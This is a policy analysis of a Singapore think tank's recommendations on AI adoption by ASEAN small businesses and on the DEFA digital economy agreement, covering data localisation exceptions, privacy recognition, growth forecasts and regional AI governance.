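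The group's first priority was to help companies redesign whole processes, and participants gave the example of one that shrinks from four days to 30 minutes. Most SMEs use AI only for single tasks, such as writing advertisements, which the participants thought brings no lasting advantage. At the 2024 summit, by contrast, the skills in demand had been coding and prompting. The participants also heard that AI projects with an outside partner are about twice as likely to lead to adoption. Partners may well help, but companies that can afford one probably already have more money and better managers, which could explain some of the difference.

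The second priority was to assess how ready each company is before offering it training for its sector, since a restaurant and a factory need different courses. Vietnam plans to give at least 500,000 SMEs assessments, advice and training by 2030, and to help at least 300,000 of them adopt digital platforms and AI applications. Thailand shares the cost when small craft and cultural businesses adopt generative AI. But no widely used index measures the readiness of SMEs, so governments would find it hard to compare programmes or decide where to spend money.

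The size of the problem is uncertain. The Tech for Good Institute puts the share of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises at 85 per cent of ASEAN's employment and 45 per cent of its GDP. On those figures, a worker in a large company produces about seven times as much as one in a smaller company. Four months earlier, the institute's *Charting the Future* (2026) put the employment share of SMEs at 67 per cent. With the same share of GDP, that would reduce the gap to about two and a half times. The two employment figures may treat the smallest businesses differently, and anyone using them to justify a training budget would want to know whether they do.

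*Charting the Future* describes an earlier discussion on 13 April 2026, which was part of a study with LinkedIn and not an SIIA event. Participants discussed using DEFA to get training certificates recognised across borders and to make it easier for skilled people to move. They warned about commercial training that fills gaps left by governments, and preferred courses that don't favour one supplier. This is sensible advice, though LinkedIn sells online courses.

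In the April account, half of the SMEs that had not adopted AI named a lack of skills as their main barrier. The August group called low trust the strongest predictor that a company had not yet adopted AI. A course will help owners who don't know how to use the tools, but trained owners who worry about where their company's data goes may still decide against using them. Low trust may not cause companies to hold back, but the August finding suggests that a programme offering only training could disappoint.

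On the third priority, rules, participants broadly agreed that a company's obligations should depend on how risky its use of AI is, not on the company's size. If the Malaysian soap maker uses AI to write product descriptions, it needs few safeguards. It needs more if it also uses AI to decide which customers may pay later, because those decisions can treat people unfairly whatever the company's size. Fixed compliance costs are still a heavier burden for small companies, so the group also wanted simpler documents and easier access to sandboxes. It saw ASEAN's voluntary guide to AI governance as a good starting point.

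The recommendations went to the third summit, which SIIA scheduled for 14–15 September 2026. SIIA's *[Closed Door] 3rd ASEAN Think Tanks Summit (ATTS)* lists inclusive AI adoption among SMEs as one of six agenda topics. ASEAN had closed the DEFA negotiations in May, so the resulting memorandum could affect only how governments carry out the treaty, not its text.

Governments had also chosen the topic before the focus group met. In June, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced that AI adoption by smaller companies would be a priority when Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027, building on work by the Philippines (The Star, *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). In November, Tham's *Deepen integration to navigate an uncertain world, PM Wong tells ASEAN leaders* (Straits Times, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had urged the leaders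 to improve access to AI. Given this timing, the summit is unlikely to have put AI on Singapore's agenda, but it could still influence details such as whether support takes the form of general courses or help for particular sectors.

### Safety, testing and liability

No SIIA work on the safety or testing of the most advanced AI models has turned up. Some may exist, since the institute publishes a great deal and may have covered the subject in closed sessions. Its absence would not be surprising, because the institute doesn't claim to specialise in technology. But a government that encourages hundreds of thousands of companies to adopt AI has some reason to care how well the models they will use have been tested.

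SMEs tend to ask what happens to their data and who is accountable when an AI system gives a wrong answer. The August focus group came closest to addressing these questions. Participants discussed certifying AI tools or publishing a list of trusted ones, along with simple guidance and a safe place to try the tools out. Both certification and a trusted list require someone to test the tools and retest them after updates, but the published account does not name a body to do this.

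None of these measures establishes who is liable when something goes wrong. If the soap maker's chatbot tells a customer in Bangkok that a soap contains no nut oil, and the customer has an allergic reaction, the soap maker, its Thai distributor or the chatbot's supplier could be to blame. A trusted list might make the mistake less likely, but the customer would still not know whom to sue, or whether to sue in Thailand or Malaysia.

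## How the recommendations compare with the signed agreement and outside evidence

ASEAN had not published DEFA's text when ministers signed it. Liang (2026) reports in *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact* that civil society groups had urged ASEAN in September 2026 to publish the text and to strengthen safeguards for privacy, workers and governments' freedom to regulate. Labour groups criticised the lack of transparency again at the signing, according to a summary on *DEFA*, a topic page of the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune. Any comparison with SIIA's recommendations therefore has to use official summaries and, for the details, the expectations of organisations that followed the talks. Most of those expectations predate the signing and could be wrong about the final wording.

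### The data rules and their exceptions

DEFA is legally binding, but its commitments can still be weak, depending on how each article is worded. If an article forbids governments to require local data storage, a government that does so breaks the treaty. But if the article only commits them to "endeavour to cooperate" on storage rules, a government can keep almost any storage law as long as it takes part in discussions. The official summaries list the subjects DEFA covers but mostly leave out the wording of its commitments.

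The firmest term to have emerged is a ban on import duties on digital transmissions, such as downloaded software. *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2026), a note by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, describes the ban as locked in. Indonesia kept the right to require customs declarations for digital imports, so some paperwork may remain even where no duty is due.

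On data localisation, techUK expected DEFA to ban only "unnecessary" requirements. Much of the effect of such a ban depends on who decides what is necessary. Under the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), each government largely decides for itself. It may keep a restriction it considers necessary for a legitimate public policy, as long as the restriction is not a cover for discrimination or protectionism. Other members cannot dispute a restriction that a government justifies by its essential security interests. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade treaty that includes four ASEAN members, is stricter. Its exception covers only restrictions that go no further than the policy goal requires, and a panel can judge whether a restriction meets that test.

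The Philippines could defend the hypothetical storage rule in the soap maker's example by saying that its police need quick access to customer records. Wording like RCEP's would largely leave that judgment to the Philippine government. Malaysia might win under wording like the CPTPP's by arguing that a duty to hand over records within 24 hours would serve the police just as well.

Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, predicted in *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025) that DEFA would probably follow RCEP's broad exceptions. JETRO also expected the treaty to enter into force 12 to 18 months after signing, far longer than the 180 days that Singapore's trade ministry later announced, so its forecasts are not fully reliable. But its forecast about exceptions fits what others expected. techUK thought that members would keep meaningful "policy space". The Asia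 Pacific Foundation of Canada, in *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, called data governance one of the most uncertain parts of the agreement and doubted that DEFA would erase national differences over localisation.

Even a ban with wide exceptions would improve on the 2019 e-commerce agreement, in which governments promised not to require local computing facilities but made that promise subject to their own laws. A localisation law could therefore hardly breach it. An RCEP-style rule would at least require a government to have a public policy reason for its restriction.

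techUK also expected members to recognise one another's data-protection laws, in a system loosely modelled on the European Union's "adequacy" decisions. Under the EU system, the European Commission examines another country's privacy law, and if the protection is essentially equivalent to Europe's, companies can send personal data there without special contracts. If Thailand recognised Malaysian law in this way, the soap maker would no longer have to prove anything to its Thai distributor. This could help small companies more than the Model Contractual Clauses or Global CBPR certificates do, because the governments do the work once for everybody.

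It could also take a long time. Eleven countries form 55 pairs, and each pair would have to agree unless ASEAN sets up a common test. A 2022 study by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum and the Asian Business Law Institute shows some of the difficulty. They compared the rules on consent in 14 Asia-Pacific jurisdictions, six of them in ASEAN. Consent has a role in all 14, but the laws differ on what counts as valid consent and on when a company may use data without it, so the same online form can comply with one country's law and break another's. The study supports SIIA's view that the region's rules don't fit together well, although a comparison of statutes cannot show how much trade is lost. Part of the study is out of date because Vietnam has since passed a new data-protection law.

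### SIIA's requests beside the treaty

The table compares SIIA's main requests with the terms that officials have described or outside organisations expected. The last column is a judgement of how much each term would require a government to do.

| SIIA's request | Known or expected terms | Likely force |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows with safeguards | Common rules on transfers; a ban on "unnecessary" localisation | Binding, but with wide exceptions |
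| Common standards | Rules on digital trade and payments; work on digital identity and trade documents | Mixed |
| Links to Global CBPR | Recognition of national privacy laws; no mention of Global CBPR in the summaries | Unclear |
| Allowance for different levels of readiness | Willing members start first and others join later | Optional by design |
| Help for small firms | Provisions to encourage them to sell across borders | Mostly cooperation |
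| A green chapter | No environmental subject in the summaries | None visible |

SIIA's requests on data flows and readiness match the signed agreement most closely. On privacy, governments seem to have chosen to recognise each other's national laws rather than use Global CBPR, the certification system SIIA proposed. The two could exist side by side, but a member whose neighbours already recognise its laws has less reason to pay for certification, except for trade outside ASEAN.

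Support for small firms may turn out to be the weakest of the partial matches. Business leaders warn in *Defa opens Asean opportunities for Singapore SMEs* (Yeo, 2026) that smaller companies may need more support to benefit from the pact. Their warning concerns Singapore, where companies have better digital infrastructure than in most of the region. According to Cepeda, Gan Kim Yong said at the signing that governments would have to invest in skills training, which suggests that much of the help will come from national budgets rather than the treaty.

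The green chapter seems to be missing from the agreement. MLex's *ASEAN concludes negotiations on digital-economy deal* (2026) includes no environmental item in its summary of ASEAN's official statement, and neither does Nuval's list of five areas of cooperation. The text could still contain a clause on data centres, but officials would probably have mentioned a whole chapter. A summary attached to Cepeda's article lists a separate Green Economy Framework among the initiatives Singapore wants to advance. ASEAN may therefore deal with the subject outside the agreement, which is closer to the fallback in SIIA's 2023 report than to its main proposal.

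### Why a match does not show influence

In 2021, before SIIA published either of its reports on the regional digital economy, governments committed to negotiating DEFA. Many other organisations also asked for similar terms, so the top half of the table does not show that ASEAN took SIIA's advice.

The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals, submitted 94 pages of suggestions for the treaty's text, drawing on the CPTPP and Singapore's partnership agreement with New Zealand and Chile. The Hinrich Foundation asked for fluid data transfers, interoperability, protection against forced disclosure of source code, and a regional ban on duties on electronic transmissions. The foundation also helped pay for SIIA's 2022 report, so the two are not fully independent of each other.

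ASEAN also had its own research. Researchers for the official DEFA study, summarised in ASEAN (2024), surveyed more than 2,000 small firms and more than 60 large companies across the ten member countries at the time. They also held over 20 sessions with ASEAN's sectoral bodies and consulted American, European and Canadian business councils. Negotiators therefore had far more material on what companies thought of data rules than SIIA's roundtables could provide.

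The match between SIIA's recommendations and the treaty is only weak evidence that SIIA influenced it. To take invented numbers, say a reader initially puts the chance that SIIA had a real influence at 20 per cent. The reader also thinks data-flow rules were 95 per cent likely to appear with that influence and 90 per cent likely without it, because so many others wanted them. Seeing those rules in the treaty should then raise the reader's estimate of SIIA's influence only to about 21 per cent.

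The green chapter is a better test of SIIA's influence because fewer people were asking for it. Suppose it had a 30 per cent chance of appearing if SIIA was influential and 3 per cent otherwise. Its appearance would have raised the estimated probability that SIIA was influential from 20 to about 71 per cent. Its absence lowers the estimate only to about 15 per cent, since even an influential think tank often fails to get an ambitious proposal adopted.

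A direct acknowledgement would be stronger evidence than this kind of inference, but no public statement by ASEAN or a member government appears to credit SIIA with any term in DEFA. Officials have taken SIIA seriously as a host, attending its meetings, giving it interviews and helping to fund its summit. An official can learn something useful at a roundtable without citing it, so the best evidence of influence would be a negotiator's account or a draft that changed after a meeting.

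### Do data restrictions cost what SIIA says?

In its 2023 report, SIIA claimed that open data flows benefit a country more than protection does, but it gave no estimate. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the World Trade Organization published simulations of several ways the world might regulate data. They estimated that global GDP would fall by about 4.5 per cent if every country closed its borders to data, and rise by about 1.7 per cent if all of them adopted open rules with safeguards.

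These results support the direction of SIIA's argument, including its insistence on safeguards. They are much less useful for deciding whether Vietnam should repeal a particular decree, because they are global estimates from a model and because a law that makes some companies keep a copy of their data in the country is much less restrictive than a complete ban on transfers. Estimates for individual ASEAN members would be more useful, and the first place to look for them is the OECD's *ASEAN Digital Trade Review* (2026), which CSIS cites in its commentary on the region.

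The OECD and WTO figures also cast doubt on the extra US$1 trillion that DEFA is meant to add by 2030. The region's combined GDP is roughly US$4 trillion, and 1.7 per cent of that is about US$68 billion, roughly a fifteenth of the DEFA figure. The two numbers measure different things, because the value of online sales includes the cost of the goods, some of those sales would only replace sales in ordinary shops, and DEFA covers payments and paperwork as well as data. Still, these differences alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

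The Singapore FinTech Association's *Data Without Borders* (2025) offers another kind of evidence, highlighting survey respondents who expect strict data transfer rules to hurt their companies' revenue. Financial technology companies are well placed to notice such rules, since banks and regulators often insist on local storage. But the association wants governments to harmonise the rules, and the people who answer a survey on data restrictions may be those who dislike them most. The respondents also reported what they expected, not losses they had measured. A stronger study would compare companies' sales before and after a country changed its law with those of similar companies in a country that did not.

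RCEP's general articles on data transfers and localisation exclude financial companies. A separate annex covers them and gives regulators a good deal of control. If DEFA follows the same practice, the companies in the survey could gain less from it than an online shop would.

Digital trade has also grown quickly under the existing rules. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that the region's digital trade exports grew by nearly 10 per cent a year between 2004 and 2022, a roughly fivefold increase. The restrictions have not prevented growth, though exports might have grown faster with fewer of them, and the average probably doesn't reflect small companies that never started exporting. DEFA's supporters therefore need to show how much growth the agreement would add.

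### The trillion-dollar forecast moves back five years

In their latest report, Google, Temasek and Bain expect the region's digital economy to reach US$1 trillion five years later than they forecast in the 2022 edition, which SIIA cited. The two forecasts are mostly comparable because the series measures gross merchandise value, the total value of what people buy through online services such as shopping, travel and food delivery. The early editions covered the region's six largest economies. If the latest one covers more countries, the delay for those six is longer than five years.

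A headline linked in Cepeda's article puts growth in 2026 at 17 per cent. If that rate continued from the US$368 billion expected for 2026, the total would be about US$690 billion in 2030 and would pass US$1 trillion during 2033. Reaching US$1 trillion by 2030 would take growth of about 28 per cent a year, while reaching the new forecast would take about 12 per cent. SIIA could not have known this in 2023. Its case for common rules doesn't depend on when the total reaches US$1 trillion, but the earlier forecast made the subject look more urgent.

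ASEAN still used the earlier date in May 2026, according to Bernama's *ASEAN Wraps Up Talks On Digital Economy Deal, Targets November Signing*. ASEAN's figure probably measures something broader than the Google series does. The official DEFA study expected the digital economy to triple to more than US$1 trillion, which implies a starting point of around US$330 billion in 2024 or earlier, while the Google total was only about US$315 billion in 2025. A Daily Tribune headline from September 2026 gives another figure, US$3 trillion by 2030. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should say what it counts, and the difference between two of them does not measure what DEFA is worth.

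Results from the first projects will be easier to interpret. Kok Ping Soon, the head of the Singapore Business Federation, told Cepeda that the test would be whether companies notice improvements, including less paperwork at borders and smoother payments. A government could measure both within a year or two, though Yeo (2026) cautions in *What is Asean’s Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?* that the benefits may take time.

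### Voluntary guides, a binding law and DEFA's terms on AI

DEFA covers artificial intelligence, but it probably sets no rules for how companies build or use it. Nuval describes the relevant part as a plan to use AI and other new technologies for innovation. JETRO expected cooperation through capacity building, such as training for officials, rather than enforceable standards. Singapore's agreement with New Zealand and Chile has a slightly firmer clause, which requires the three governments to "endeavour to promote" ethical frameworks for AI, but even this would be hard to breach unintentionally.

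The more detailed regional advice is in two voluntary guides, neither of which carries penalties. The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centricity, and gives companies practical steps for applying them. For example, it advises companies to decide how closely a person must supervise an AI system based on the likelihood and severity of harm. A 2025 supplement on generative AI covers deepfakes, false answers and leaks of confidential data, and recommends testing and incident reporting.

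Vietnam has gone further, passing an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems, including an assessment against required standards. It also applies to foreign companies that operate in Vietnam. If the soap maker expands there and uses AI to decide which customers may pay later, it cannot defend itself to a Vietnamese regulator by saying it followed ASEAN's guide.

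One argument for voluntary regional rules is that ASEAN's members differ greatly in their capacity to enforce binding ones. A duty to test high-risk AI systems achieves little in a country with no one qualified to check the tests. Voluntary guides are also easier to revise. ASEAN added its supplement on generative AI a year after the first guide, whereas DEFA took almost three years to negotiate. Voluntary rules also let a government that is unsure which AI rules work learn from Vietnam's experience before it commits itself.

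But voluntary tools often go unused. Few companies seem to use even the free Model Contractual Clauses. Following an AI guide means spending money on testing and supervision, often for the benefit of other people, so there is even less reason to expect every company to do it. The guide also gives no remedy to a customer wrongly refused credit by an AI system.

Waiting could also harm trade. If other members follow Vietnam and pass their own laws, each may define high risk differently and require its own assessment. Small companies would then have to deal with differing AI laws, as they already do with data laws, and governments would find it harder to align the laws once regulators and companies had adapted to them. This is the strongest reason for binding regional rules, and SIIA's argument about fragmented data laws applies to AI almost unchanged.

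A complete regional AI law would be premature, because little is known about which rules work and few members could enforce such a law. A narrower commitment looks more promising, in which governments use common definitions of risk and accept each other's test results if the tests meet a shared standard, but each decides which uses to restrict. Vietnam could then keep its law without Laos having to copy it, and a company that had tested its credit system to the shared standard in one country would not have to pay for the same test in another.
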